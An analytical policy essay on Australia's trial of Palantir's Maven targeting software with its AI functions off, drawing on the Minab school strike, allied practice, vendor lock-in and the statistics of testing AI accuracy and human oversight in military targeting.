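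Palantir denies that its software was at fault and says it isn't responsible for the underlying data or for identifying deficiencies in intelligence. The earlier report that an AI algorithm had identified the target now looks incomplete at best, since the officials say the error began in an old record that nobody had corrected. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* points out that the available reporting doesn't establish that an AI system decided to attack the school. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, has said that people kept the final authority over what to strike and when.

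Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks. The finding, which isn't binding, covered the strike in Minab and another the same day in Lamerd that killed 22 people. The mission also said that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify that the school was a military target.

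An advocate of early use can find support in this account. The main errors were in a database and a rushed plan, and a force could have made both without AI. The advocate can also cite the changes made to Maven since the strike as an example of improvement through use. According to a person familiar with the matter, Palantir has added functions that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. The same person said these functions had already caught some anomalies.

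That improvement, however, came only after more than 150 people had been killed. The timing is also awkward for the argument, because Central Command was one of the first five commands under the Pentagon's 2024 contract for Maven, and after almost two years some of its staff still misunderstood what the software checked. Practice had evidently made them fast without correcting this basic misunderstanding. A trial could have corrected it cheaply by loading a record that was ten years out of date and asking users whether they expected a warning. A force learns from its errors in operational use only if somebody notices them, and in targeting that may not happen until after a strike.

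Public information about the Iran school strike may stay limited for a while. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reports that advisers to Hegseth told staff they intended to withhold the report until after the US elections at the earliest. No public version has appeared since. Draft defence bills in both houses of Congress contain provisions to force its release. Australia may learn more privately, but its public debate about AI in targeting has to proceed without the findings of the most relevant investigation.

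### How the United States adopted Maven first and formalised it later

Nine days after the strike on Minab, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg signed a memo ordering that Maven become a programme of record, an approved acquisition programme with its own line in the defence budget. The military was already using Maven in every combatant command by then, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026).

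DefenseScoop obtained a copy of the memo, and its article *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026) describes the memo's almost two dozen instructions. Feinberg wrote that the new status would ensure rigorous testing standards and create clear lines of accountability. He set a deadline of the end of September 2026, but allowed officials to adjust the timetable if a task would disrupt delivery of Maven to the forces. No announcement that the Pentagon met the deadline has surfaced.

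Australia is trying to learn what it needs before it buys, whereas the Pentagon spread the software through its commands and then began formalising testing and accountability. Probasco thinks this order explains Maven's success. She told DefenseScoop for *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026) that the platform had done so well because it had very little structure, and that it wouldn't have grown as fast if it had become a programme of record earlier. She also said in the interview that the armed services had lacked formal training for Maven because it wasn't yet such a programme. The lack of structure therefore had a drawback too, and it may have contributed to the false expectations at Central Command, though no investigator has publicly made that link.

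Use of Maven has clearly grown. It reportedly had more than 20,000 users in May 2025, and a Pentagon official put the number at more than 100,000 in September 2026 (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). The Marine Corps has opened the platform to all its units and replaced its manual situation reports with a Maven application. For the 2027 financial year, the Pentagon has requested US$2.3 billion for Maven and a related battle-management network. Use on this scale suggests that people find the software useful, although some have little choice once their reports have to go through it.

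It also makes the software hard to replace. Virginia Burger, an analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, a Washington watchdog, told DefenseScoop that Maven was now as permanent as a Pentagon programme can get. A former senior defence official warned that if Maven became the main command platform for all the services, the Pentagon would be locked into it for a decade.

The memo fits a wider policy of fielding AI quickly. In his January 2026 AI strategy, Hegseth told the department to accept that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that doesn't fully behave as its users intend. He set a goal of deploying the latest commercial models within 30 days of public release, and listed testing and certification among the areas where officials should remove obstacles.

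Hegseth had already cut the Pentagon's Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which independently judges whether new systems work under combat conditions. In a May 2025 memo, he reduced it to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader, about half its previous staff. He argued that the office duplicated work done elsewhere and slowed the delivery of weapons, and that the cut would save more than US$300 million a year. Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, replied that such a small office might be unable to oversee critical programmes properly.

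Hegseth has a point that layers of testing can duplicate one another, and the armed services still run their own tests. But an independent office is useful because it doesn't answer to the people who have promised to deliver the system. Feinberg's memo also weakens that separation by moving the power to accept Maven's security risks from the imagery agency to Emil Michael's research and engineering office. In the same memo, Feinberg asks Michael for a plan to speed up the military's wider command network. One former official told DefenseScoop that the rush had probably left flaws in the system's security. The official gave no evidence of a specific flaw, and the Pentagon declined to comment.

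The American example therefore shows that a force can adopt such a platform quickly and that its users will like it, but not that the force can test it properly afterwards, because the promised testing comes when the Pentagon has fewer independent testers and far more users who would object to losing the software.

### Ukraine and Poland

Ukraine tests its software much closer to the fighting. Kravchenko reports in *It will help predict Russian moves and choose effective scenarios of action* that several combat units are already testing SPECTR, a platform that analyses combat data, looks for patterns and generates recommendations for commanders. The developers also want it to predict enemy moves. The defence ministry's AI centre, which opened in March 2026 with British support, is building the platform to run inside the armed forces' existing digital systems.

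A combat unit can check a predicted enemy move against what the enemy actually does, which no sandbox allows. The ministry has not published results, however, so SPECTR shows that Ukraine is willing to try such software, but not yet that the software works. Ukraine's choice also differs from Australia's, because Ukrainian units are under attack whether or not they use the software, and a tool that is right somewhat more often than a tired staff officer could save lives immediately. An Australian headquarters at peace gains no such immediate benefit from an unproven recommendation.

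Poland borders Russia's Kaliningrad region and has strong reasons to adopt Maven quickly. But its defence minister said that three years of testing, discussions and military exercises came before its agreement for the software, according to TechRadar's *Palantir signs another major government defense deal*. The five-year agreement is worth about US$300 million and covers every branch of the Polish forces. Supporters of the Australian trial can cite the three years, while critics can reply that Poland's testing included military exercises and led to a decision. It is unclear from the minister's description whether Poland ran the AI functions from the start.

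China and Russia are presumably working on similar tools, but armed forces seldom publish reliable accounts of their targeting software, so outsiders can't say how far a year's delay would put Australia behind them. The effect of a delay on Australia's work with its allies is easier to see.

### When an ally's AI makes the recommendation

Turning off the AI in Australia's copy of Maven doesn't keep AI out of Australian decisions. An American headquarters could use a model to find a target, then pass the target to an Australian unit better placed to strike it. Maven makes such transfers easier because its disclosure tool can automatically send releasable intelligence products to partner networks, according to Palantir documentation that CSIS reviewed.

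The article on The Cove in which a commander has ninety seconds to decide is about this problem. In the scenario, a partner country supplied the model that produced the recommendation, and a partner intelligence cell spent sixteen hours studying the target's movements. The commander has never met anyone in that cell. The screen shows a confidence score of 0.94, and the Australian legal officer has thirty seconds to give advice. The commander asks whether they are working to the partner's standard or to Australia's.

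The standards differ in wording. American policy calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", Britain's for "appropriate human oversight", and NATO's for clear human responsibility. All three rest on the same law of war, but each implies different procedures, training and records. The article argues that Australia hasn't chosen between them in published doctrine, and that in practice its commanders work to whatever standard the partner has built into the tool. The author gives no source for the scenario and doesn't speak for Defence, but mentions at the end having "been in the room".

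The best argument for not waiting may be that keeping Australia's own AI off would leave its commanders exposed to errors from allies' AI while denying them practice at spotting such errors. Suppose an ally sends a message that a command vehicle is parked at a crossroads, with no other details. Australian officers who had worked with computer vision would know to ask whether a person or a model identified the vehicle, how old the image was, and whether the model tended to confuse command vehicles with ordinary vans. Officers without that experience might take the message at face value, or reject good intelligence because they didn't know how to check it.

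The practice doesn't have to wait for Australia to enable its own AI, though. The Cove suggests procedures that a unit could rehearse now:

- The operator reads out the recommendation, its confidence score, the name of the model and where the data came from, and the commander acknowledges each item before authorising anything.
- Staff mark a recommendation if a partner supplied it, if nobody knows what data trained the model, or if the model has changed recently. The mark doesn't stop the strike, but it changes what the unit must record and review afterwards.
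- A second authority must agree when the likely civilian harm passes a set threshold or when the recommendation comes from a partner.
- The legal officer asks whether the target is lawful on the evidence that the unit holds independently of the AI.

The last of these would be the hardest to follow. If the evidence consists of classified imagery that the ally won't share, the Australian unit may have nothing independent to check. Australian officers are entitled to refuse in that case, but doing so would be uncomfortable in the middle of a joint operation. Defence could negotiate access to that evidence in advance. It could also feed recorded allied recommendations into the sandbox, including some that are deliberately wrong, and see which ones officers catch. The coalition problem is a strong reason to train people on AI outputs soon, but a weaker reason to connect Maven or rush its AI into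 Australian operations.

### Electronic-warfare systems that learn in the field

A different complaint is that Australia's rules could keep some useful systems out of service altogether. *Australian Defence AI policy risks writing modern EW out of the force* (2026), published in the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's The Strategist, argues this about electronic warfare (EW), which includes jamming the radio links that control drones. The author's company works on EW systems and would benefit if Defence bought more of them.

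A traditional jammer compares a signal with a library of known threats and gives a programmed response. Engineers might update the library every few months. A "cognitive" jammer detects a signal, classifies it, chooses a response and learns from the result, so its behaviour can change within hours. Its main advantage is that it can respond to signals nobody has seen before, which also means that testers cannot establish in advance everything it will do.

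The article argues that a system that learns in the field can't meet the Australian policy's demand for traceable inputs and outputs. A sensible Accountable Officer would then refuse to approve it, because approval means answering for behaviour nobody could have predicted. In February 2026, by contrast, the US Army dropped detailed specifications for electronic warfare and invited companies to propose solutions to a broad set of problems. The author expects this difference to make the two countries' systems harder to combine.

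The article illustrates the stakes with two NATO exercises in 2025. In Estonia, about ten drone operators on a Ukrainian-led opposing side put two battalions out of action in half a day. Off Portugal, a Ukrainian-led team beat NATO naval forces in all five scenarios. These results support the general claim that forces without recent practice can lose badly to forces that have it. They don't show that a cognitive jammer would have changed the outcome, since the article reports no test of one in either exercise.

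Whether the policy excludes these systems depends on what "traceable" means. If Defence must explain why a model chose a particular response, the author is probably right that it does. If Defence need only log the signal detected, the model version and the response sent, a learning system could comply. The policy's requirement for proportionate controls favours the more lenient reading for a jammer, whose effects usually end when someone switches it off. The author accepts that jamming can still do harm, for instance by cutting off an ambulance's radio. He would judge officials on how rigorously they tested and supervised the system, rather than on whether they predicted everything it did.

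That proposal would help electronic warfare more than it would help Maven. The article calls the policy's traceability standard appropriate for AI in a "kinetic kill chain", which includes Maven's work helping officers choose targets for missiles.

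## The case that the trial leaves the main problems untouched

Australia will rely on one American company, Palantir, for the platform whether it turns on Maven's AI early or late. Palantir's critics think this dependence matters more than the order of the steps. They want to know who supplies the software, who oversees it and whether Defence could stop using it. If they are right, Defence could resolve every technical question through the trial and still be unable to run its targeting without Palantir.

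Turning the AI off does little to prevent dependence on the platform. A force can replace a model, though the Pentagon has found this slow. It is harder to replace the data connections and workflows around which staff organise their jobs, and the Australian trial probably leaves these parts of Maven running. Isolating the platform helps more, because no live operation depends on it yet.

### What the contract records show

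On 6 February 2026 Defence signed a contract with Palantir worth about A$7.64 million. Eight weeks later it increased the value by A$2.75 million, or 36 per cent, to A$10.39 million. *Contract Notice View* (2026), the contract's entry on the government procurement website AusTender, lists the Cyber Warfare Division as the branch responsible and gives no reason for the increase.

Defence used a limited tender, in which a department approaches chosen suppliers instead of opening the contract to everyone, and it invited only Palantir. It justified this by saying that the original supplier was extending or continuing an existing product and the new deliveries had to be compatible. That seems reasonable, because an extension has to work with the existing system, but it also means that one purchase from Palantir can justify the next. In *Palantir’s Australian expansion* (2026), a podcast from the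 Australian news site Crikey, the reporter Cam Wilson said he believed, but wasn't certain, that the contract followed a similar one with the same division that had ended in late 2025.

These records don't show that the contract pays for the Maven trial. The purchase order, released under freedom-of-information law in the Department of Defence's *Palantir Terms of Service* (2026), has the same contract number as the AusTender entry and charges for a "Palantir Platform" over two financial years, but the word "Maven" appears nowhere in the released papers. Tran (2026), in *Palantir surveils everybody but its own misleading accounts*, reports that the same division also awarded Palantir A$7.1 million in 2024 for "Data Services" until December 2027. Either contract could cover the trial, as could an arrangement that Defence hasn't published.

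### The dispute over Palantir's staff

In March 2026 Crikey obtained a contract between Defence and Palantir. According to Hawkins' summary of Crikey's story, the arrangements include embedding Palantir staff in the department and handling Australian data, on terms notably favourable to the company. Hawkins is a critic, and "favourable" is his judgement rather than a finding.

At the June hearing, officials disputed the claim about staff. According to iTnews, Major General Vagg said Palantir's field representatives help set up the software but are "in no way embedded" in the units running the trial.

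Both accounts could be true. Vagg was speaking about the units in the Maven trial, whereas the contract Crikey reported may concern the Cyber Warfare Division. A contract can also allow a company to place staff in a department without the department ever using that option. And "embedded" has no fixed meaning. If an engineer visits a headquarters three days a week to repair data feeds, a critic might call them embedded while a general might call them a field representative. Defence could settle most of this by publishing how many Palantir employees have access to the trial, what they can see and whether the units could keep the platform running without them.

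Having company engineers close by is useful, as when they helped soldiers improve Maven in the American exercises. But the military becomes too dependent on the company if those engineers are the only ones who understand how the system works.

### How a trial can create dependence

Suppose Defence uses Maven in its sandbox for a year and then wants to compare it with a rival product. By then it may have gone through several steps that favour Palantir:

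1. Engineers fit the data to the platform. One feed may describe a ship by its radio identifier and another by its position and length, so somebody has to write rules that tell Maven when the two are the same ship. A rival's software would need its own version of those rules.
2. Staff build workflows on the screens. They settle who sees a possible target first, who can reject it and where the decision goes next. Manuals and exercises then start to assume those screens.
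3. Officers become skilled with the product and train their successors on it. In a comparison the rival seems slow, partly because nobody has practised with it.
4. The same officers write the requirements for the permanent system, and describe what they know.
5. Defence asks for something compatible with its existing data and workflows. It can then justify another limited tender, with Palantir as the only company invited.

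None of these steps requires AI or bad faith. Hawkins himself says bad faith isn't needed, since officials under pressure to deliver buy the mature product.

British politicians have given a real but disputed example. In a House of Commons debate on 10 February 2026, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Ministry of Defence* (2026), the Liberal Democrat Calum Miller said that Palantir had accepted £1 for a trial of its data services during the Covid pandemic, and that its later contracts with the health service and the Ministry of Defence were worth more than £500 million. The Labour MP Dawn Butler called the £1 deal a trap to get the company's foot in the door. The sequence fits the argument, but satisfied customers also buy more, and we can't tell from the totals alone which explanation is right.

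Australia has spent far less. Hawkins puts Defence's total spending with Palantir since 2013 at more than A$26 million, so leaving now should be much easier for Australia than for a force with many users. The steps above are a forecast, and Defence could still interrupt them.

Defence could, for example, use the trial to test how hard it would be to switch suppliers. A small team would export the data and the rules for combining it, load them into another company's product, and record how long the work took and what broke. A three-week move would suggest that the fear of dependence is exaggerated, but Defence would want to know about a nine-month one before it signed for a permanent system.

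### Owning the data and being able to leave

Defence and Palantir answer concerns about dependence mainly by talking about data. According to Hawkins, Defence has described its data as "strictly sovereign". The Department of Defence release contains two versions of Palantir's terms of service but does not make clear which governs the February contract. In both, the customer owns its data, including the models and analyses it creates on the platform, and Palantir may process the data only to provide its services. One version specifies that the customer hosts the software itself, in Australia.

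If Defence enforces these terms, they offer good protection against Palantir taking Australian data, but they do less to help Defence stop using Palantir's software. After the agreement ends, the customer can ask for 30 days of access to retrieve its data. Defence would own the rules for recognising that two reports describe the same ship, but it would have no right to the software that runs them.

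Other clauses limit how far the customer can check the product or learn from it:

- The customer needs Palantir's permission to carry out penetration tests, in which specialists attack a system to find its weaknesses. One version also denies the customer any right to audit or inspect the company beyond what the law requires.
- The customer must allow Palantir remote access to the software that connects its data, as necessary to provide the service. A closed sandbox would presumably need an exception.
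- Palantir's total liability is usually capped at the previous 12 months' fees or US$100,000, whichever is greater.
- The customer may not use or evaluate the technology in order to design software with similar functions.

The ban on designing similar software may conflict with the trial's purpose, which is to write requirements for a permanent solution. A narrow reading would forbid only copying Palantir's product, and a list of what commanders need isn't a software design. But if a rival won the later contract, Palantir's lawyers might ask where the rival's specification came from. Defence can easily remove the doubt by stating in an order form, which overrides the general terms, that the trial's findings may be used in an open tender.

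Defence may already have agreed exceptions like this. In an email the Department of Defence (2026) released separately, an official told Palantir it had to accept the government's supplier code of conduct before the parties could sign a contract. So the department adds its own conditions, at least when government policy requires it to.

It is also unclear who outside Defence checks the arrangement. In November 2025 an independent assessor found that Palantir met the "protected" level of an Australian government security scheme, which opens its products to more agencies. Palantir said this showed it could meet "stringent national security and privacy standards". But the Australian Signals Directorate, which sets the scheme's requirements, told Tran (2026), in *‘We kill enemies’*, that it doesn't sign off or approve the assessments, which are commercial arrangements between the assessor and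 the company. A good result is some evidence about security, but not a government judgement that Defence should rely on Palantir.

Parliament has done little beyond asking questions at hearings. Weisenberger (2026), in *The global reckoning over Palantir and Cellebrite*, wrote in September that Australia had held no inquiry into Palantir, while several European countries had cut contracts with it. The Australian Greens' *Cancel Palantir's Contracts* calls on the government to audit and cancel the company's contracts. The audit is easier to defend than the cancellation, since nobody outside the government can yet say what Australia would lose by cancelling.

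### Britain's case for staying with Palantir

Britain shows that long use of the company's software can lead to further agreements without a competition. On 30 December 2025 its Ministry of Defence signed one with Palantir worth £240.6 million over three years, or about £80 million a year. Martin Wrigley, a Liberal Democrat MP, said this was nearly three times the value of the previous contract.

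British law requires a justification for such an award, and the Ministry of Defence published one beforehand in a notice, *UK5* (2025). The ministry acknowledged that only Palantir can license the architecture its data analysis runs on. Changing supplier, it said, would mean rebuilding that architecture, getting security accreditation for the new systems and retraining staff. It would also reduce the ministry's capability and its ability to work with NATO allies, and disrupt operations already under way. The steps above would create much the same problems in Australia, though on a far smaller scale.

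The ministry had a reason to make switching suppliers sound hard, because it had to show that doing so would cause disproportionate difficulty. The notice doesn't estimate the money or time involved. Still, a buyer that publishes such a statement loses bargaining power, because the supplier can read it too.

Luke Pollard, the minister who answered for the agreement in the Commons, defended it on several grounds. Palantir's tools support British operations daily, and the previous government had signed the original agreement in 2022. The new one came with a wider partnership in which Palantir promised to invest £1.5 billion in the UK and help small British firms enter the American market. British defence data stays in the UK under the ministry's control, and Palantir can't change the system its software runs on without the ministry's consent.

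Two MPs asked whether there was an exit strategy. Pollard told one that the ministry took lock-in very seriously and that the data was sovereign. He told the other that the ministry kept all contracts under review and wanted more British AI companies to work with defence. Neither reply described how the ministry would leave or how long it would take.

The Ministry of Defence's agreement with Palantir did not need separate Treasury approval because it fell within the ministry's existing budgets, according to a written answer in Parallel Parliament's *Palantir* (2026). The ministry's *MOD Palantir Enterprise Agreement* (2026) lists its quarterly measures: platform availability, how fast Palantir responds to problems, whether the platform meets the needs of particular programmes, and social commitments such as creating jobs. None of them tracks whether Britain is becoming more or less able to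 change supplier. Australia could include such a measure in any permanent contract, such as a yearly test of moving a sample of data and workflows to another product.

### Germany's search for alternatives

Germany is looking for alternatives before it depends on one platform. In April, Vice Admiral Thomas Daum, head of the German military's cyber command, ruled out buying Maven for now. His force is instead assessing 30 AI tools to speed up battlefield decisions, most from German companies, according to Prothom Alo's *German military evaluating 30 AI tool for introduction from 2027*, which cites an interview in the business newspaper Handelsblatt. Daum hoped for a prototype in the second quarter of 2027 and expected full introduction in 2028.

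This gives Germany a comparison that the Australian trial lacks. If one company's map is slow or another's data is hard to export, German officers can see it while the companies are still competing. An Australian officer who finds Maven slow can't tell whether the cause is the product or the difficulty of the task.

This approach takes Germany longer. NATO commands and several allies already use Maven, so German headquarters will have to exchange data with a platform they don't own. Some of the 30 tools may do only part of what Maven does, so they may not be able to replace it. If Germany eventually buys everything from a single domestic company, it will depend on that company instead of a foreign one. That would ease its worries about Washington but wouldn't necessarily lower prices or make it easier to switch suppliers. Nobody can say whether the alternatives perform as well as Maven until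 there is a prototype.

Australia could combine the two approaches by keeping Maven in the sandbox and putting two or three other products through the same recorded exercise. That would cost far less than replacing a platform later, and would make the trial a better source of requirements.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

A buyer can also lose part of a platform while keeping the rest. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over Claude, Maven's language model, shows how quickly this can happen. According to headlines in iTnews' *Latest News*, Anthropic had no intention of easing its restrictions on military use on 25 February 2026, but by 2 March President Trump had directed US agencies to drop its AI and OpenAI was moving in. The war with Iran had just begun, so the order came at about the time US forces were using Maven most heavily.

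The order matters to other countries regardless of what has happened in the dispute since. Maven's users faced losing a major component without any change to its maps or workflows, because of a disagreement over permitted uses rather than a fault in the model. An ally with the same model in its copy of Maven would have had no say in Anthropic's restrictions or the president's response, though the order was addressed to American agencies and Palantir might have kept supplying the model to others.

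Defence could protect itself in part with a contract that gives it notice before Palantir removes a model, a named substitute and the right to keep the old version during the change. It would still have to test the replacement. The Australian trial isn't exposed to the risk of losing a model while the AI stays off, which favours the cautious approach, but it also gives officers no practice in coping with that loss.

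The platform itself carries a similar risk. One version of the released terms allows Palantir to suspend access immediately if a government authority requests or orders it. Both versions require the customer to comply with American export rules. There is no sign that the American government has considered using such powers against Australia, and software on Defence's own servers might run for a while without the company's support. The risk is small for a close ally, but it would matter most in a war in which the two governments disagreed.

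### Governing AI across the whole force

The critics' case extends beyond Palantir. In a June 2026 commentary, The Strategist, published by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), argues that the government funds AI across almost every line of the defence budget but doesn't govern it across those lines. The article doesn't discuss Maven, but leaving the AI off in a single sandbox doesn't affect two of the programmes it cites: an air battle management system costing up to A$3.15 billion and an intelligence ground station programme costing up to A$1.99 billion. Both are meant to shorten the time between detecting something and responding.

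The author accepts that Australia needs the speed, but warns that in a crisis, such as a standoff over Taiwan, a series of fast alerts could push leaders into decisions on readiness before the intelligence is complete. To slow such decisions, the article proposes thresholds at which a human must review a recommendation before anyone acts on it. It also calls for a way to audit important decisions made with AI's help, and for a public statement of the decisions that Australia won't hand to AI.

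Suppose a platform recommends moving a missile unit because several Chinese ships have changed course. In an ordinary week, the local commander might act on the recommendation alone. During a standoff, it could go to a senior officer under a threshold rule, and that officer would ask what else might explain the ships' movement and how the other side would read the response. The delay would last a few minutes or hours and could, in some cases, prevent an escalation that neither government wanted.

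The article doesn't set out who would decide that a crisis had begun, which recommendations would have to wait or what would happen if missiles were already in the air. Those details would determine whether the thresholds were useful or dangerous. If the thresholds covered too much, commanders would look for ways around them. The article also wrongly attributes a requirement for informed human judgement in targeting to Article 36, which concerns the review of weapons. The duty to take precautions in an attack, including checking the target, is in Article 57 of the same treaty.

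Even so, the proposal exposes a problem that changing the order of testing can't solve. A threshold has to apply to every system that might feed a decision, including an ally's, because an alert from a system it doesn't cover can start the same rush. The Maven trial would be a convenient place to rehearse a threshold, even with the AI off. Staff could write the recommendations by hand, and the exercise would show how long senior review takes and whether officers wait for it.

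## What a trial with AI switched off can and cannot show

Defence could learn a lot about its data, procedures and staff from a year of using Maven with its AI off. It couldn't learn how often the AI is wrong, because there would be no AI output to check. If the trial goes well, senators may hear that officers have used Maven for a year without serious problems, and take this as evidence for turning on functions that nobody in the trial has used.

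### What each function can show without AI

Officials haven't listed what they switched off, so the table infers what still works from public descriptions of Maven.

| Function | With the AI off | What the trial can measure |
|---|---|---|
| Joining up data feeds | Works | How old reports are when they reach the map, and how often one ship appears as two |
| Shared map | Works, perhaps with fewer objects on it | Position errors, and whether two headquarters see the same picture |
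| Target list and approvals | Works | Time spent at each step, lost or duplicated targets, decisions with no recorded approver |
| Searching imagery | Automatic detection stops; analysts search by eye | How many vehicles analysts find, miss and mislabel |
| Ranking weapons for a strike | Ambiguous | The accuracy of a fixed formula, if one is running; otherwise, how well officers choose unaided |
| Planning an operation | Staff share plans but get no generated options | How long planning takes and how many options staff consider |
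| Releasing intelligence to partners | The portal may work; its language-model policy library stops | How long a release takes and how often staff misapply the rules |
| Answering questions and summarising text | Stops | How long staff need to find and summarise the same material |

Maven's weapon ranking may be ordinary optimisation instead of a learned model. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) classes programs that follow human-written rules as "procedural AI" and leaves them to standard software testing, because for a tester they are "just software". If Maven's ranking follows such rules, Defence can test it thoroughly in the current trial, provided the ranking is switched on.

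A ranking that a model learned from officers' past choices, by contrast, might favour one aircraft merely because officers had often picked it in training. Defence can ask Palantir which kind of ranking it is buying, and can also test the ranking directly. For example, if testers move one aircraft closer to the target and change nothing else, that aircraft shouldn't drop down the list. The guidebook calls this method metamorphic testing, which means checking that an output responds sensibly to a known change in the input. It is useful when nobody knows the single right answer, as often happens when choosing a weapon.

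Imagery can arrive with labels from an outside model, so staff would also need to remove those labels, or at least record which images had them, before treating the results as a measure of human performance.

### Using the trial as a baseline

The trial's most valuable product could be a record of how well people work without AI. Toh and Ayoub (2026) argue in *The Business of Military AI*, a report for the Brennan Center for Justice, that many claims about the technology's effectiveness remain untested. Maven's speed figures are an example. GZERO Media (2026), citing Katrina Manson, reports that the system could process around 1,000 targets a day before it had language models and 5,000 afterwards. Like the strike totals from Iran, these figures come without error rates, so a commander can't tell how many of the extra 4,000 were worth having.

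A fair comparison would use similar staff and scenarios with three set-ups: the tools a headquarters has today, Maven with the AI off, and Maven with the AI on. The difference between the first two would show the value of joined-up data and a shared workflow, and the difference between the last two would show what the models add. The American claim that 20 people matched a cell of 2,000 mixes these two effects.

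The same officers can't repeat a scenario, because they would remember where the missile launcher was. Defence could instead use two teams and two scenarios of similar difficulty. Team A would run a coastal scenario with the AI off and then an inland one with it on, while Team B would run the coastal scenario with the AI on and then the inland one with it off. Averaging the AI's apparent benefit across the two scenarios would largely cancel the differences between the teams. Two teams would still be too few for a confident result, so Defence would need to repeat the design with more teams.

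Practice can also distort the comparison. Suppose officers take 30 minutes to prepare a target with the AI off when the trial starts, and 18 minutes with it on two years later. If practice alone would have cut the time to 20 minutes, the AI accounts for only two of the 12 minutes saved. Defence would therefore have to repeat some AI-off runs when it tested the AI, instead of relying on results from 2026.

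The trial should record errors and workload as well as time. The US Department of Defense's *DOD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which covers operational testing of AI-enabled systems, lists accuracy, unintended actions, response time and workload among the measures. It also calls for assessments of how operators think and how their bodies respond under strain. AI could halve a headquarters' time per target but leave analysts exhausted from checking twice as many boxes. Defence could detect that added fatigue only if it had also measured how tired analysts were without the AI.

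### Failures that can't occur with the AI off

The trial will show analysts' detection errors, but these don't predict a model's errors. A tired analyst may miss a truck at the end of a shift and spot the next one, whereas a model may miss every truck under a particular kind of netting because its training images contained no examples. Consistent errors like the model's are more dangerous in some ways, because an enemy who discovers them can exploit them.

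With the language models off, Maven also produces no invented text. It can display a false report that somebody has filed, but it can't write a fluent summary that mentions a unit found in none of the reports. The UK Ministry of Defence warns in its AI directive that credible but incorrect output from generative AI may mislead operators into poor decisions. An officer who spends a year reading only filed reports on Maven gets no practice at spotting such output.

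The trial also cannot show whether a model's confidence scores are accurate, because the model produces no scores while it is switched off. If the scores are meant to be probabilities, about nine in ten detections scored 0.9 should be correct. Testers check this by collecting several hundred detections with scores near 0.9 and counting how many were right. If only seven in ten were, officers who trusted the score would be wrong three times as often as they expected.

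An ordinary trial with the AI switched off provides no evidence about automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without sufficient checking. It may even make the problem worse, if officers come to trust the map and then extend that trust to the AI's suggestions when they appear on the same screen. But testers could measure the bias in part by writing recommendations by hand, presenting them as the software's and making some of them wrong. This would show how often officers accept a bad recommendation under time pressure. It couldn't replace a test with the real model, because people would probably invent mistakes that look plausible to other people, and a model's mistakes can be stranger.

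### How many tests it takes

Suppose Defence wants to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that a model makes errors in fewer than 1 per cent of cases. If its true error rate were exactly 1 per cent, the chance of getting through $n$ independent trials without an error would be $0.99^n$. Testers need this chance to be no more than 5 per cent:

$$0.99^n \le 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.99} \approx 298.1$$

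To show with 95 per cent confidence that a model's error rate is below 1 per cent, testers need 299 trials without an error, or 473 if they allow one. To show that the rate is below 0.1 per cent, they need 2,995 without an error. A trial with AI switched off does not count towards these totals, however long it lasts, because the model makes no attempts.

A model well within the error limit can still fail such a test. With a true error rate of 0.5 per cent, it would have only about a 22 per cent chance of completing 299 trials without an error. A force that doesn't want to reject good models has to run a larger test that allows a few errors.

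The trials also have to be independent. A drone video of one parked truck may contain thousands of frames, but a model that recognises the truck in one frame will probably recognise it in the next, so the frames amount to little more than one trial. And the trials have to cover the conditions that matter. If 290 of the 299 images show clear weather and nine show snow, a perfect result still allows for an error rate of up to about 28 per cent in snow.

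Even a 1 per cent false-alarm rate may be too high. Suppose 50 of the 10,000 vehicles in an area are missile launchers. A model that finds 90 per cent of the launchers and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the other vehicles would mark 45 launchers and about 100 other vehicles, so more than two-thirds of its detections would be wrong. Testers therefore measure both recall, the share of real targets that a model finds, and precision, the share of its detections that are correct. They also need to test the model where targets are about as rare as they would be in war.

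### Accuracy in unfamiliar conditions

An accuracy figure from one place may not hold in another. The military news site Defense One (2017) reported on an early field trial of Project Maven's algorithms, in which analysts in the Middle East used them on video from a small ScanEagle drone. The software correctly identified people, cars and types of building about 60 per cent of the time after a few days, and about 80 per cent after just over a week and a handful of updates. Advocates of early use can point to how quickly the developers fixed the problems once they had field data. But the improvement was on video from that deployment, so it doesn't show how the updated software would have performed elsewhere.

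Weather can also reduce accuracy, as soldiers found when an algorithm deteriorated during the Scarlet Dragon exercises. Press reports in 2024 put Maven's accuracy in snow at below 30 per cent, compared with about 60 per cent overall. No official test report has surfaced that confirms the snow figure or gives the number of images behind it. The figure also describes old software. The models have reportedly improved since then, but CSIS gives no newer accuracy figure for snow or any other condition. The 2024 figure is therefore poor evidence of Maven's accuracy today, and the reported improvement still needs to be tested.

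Toh and Ayoub report a more recent case, in which autonomous drones that American start-ups sent to Ukraine were error-prone and failed against fairly basic jamming. These drones do different jobs from Maven, but they too met conditions their developers hadn't prepared them for.

Some objects are also harder for algorithms to learn than others. According to the Modern War Institute (2026), a research centre at the US Military Academy, algorithms can recognise objects on a larger scale than people, but not necessarily more accurately, and they help if the object has a definable signature. A tank has such a signature, but a civilian lorry with rockets hidden in the back may not, at least in an ordinary photograph.

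Australia's concern would be that a model trained mostly on images of deserts or European farmland might struggle to find boats among mangroves or launchers under jungle canopy. It isn't publicly clear which images Maven's models were trained on. A trial with AI switched off can't show how well they would work in such terrain, but Australian forces could use it to collect the images needed for a test. They know where their own vehicles and boats are during an exercise, so they could accurately label images of them taken in northern Australia.

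### What official guidance requires

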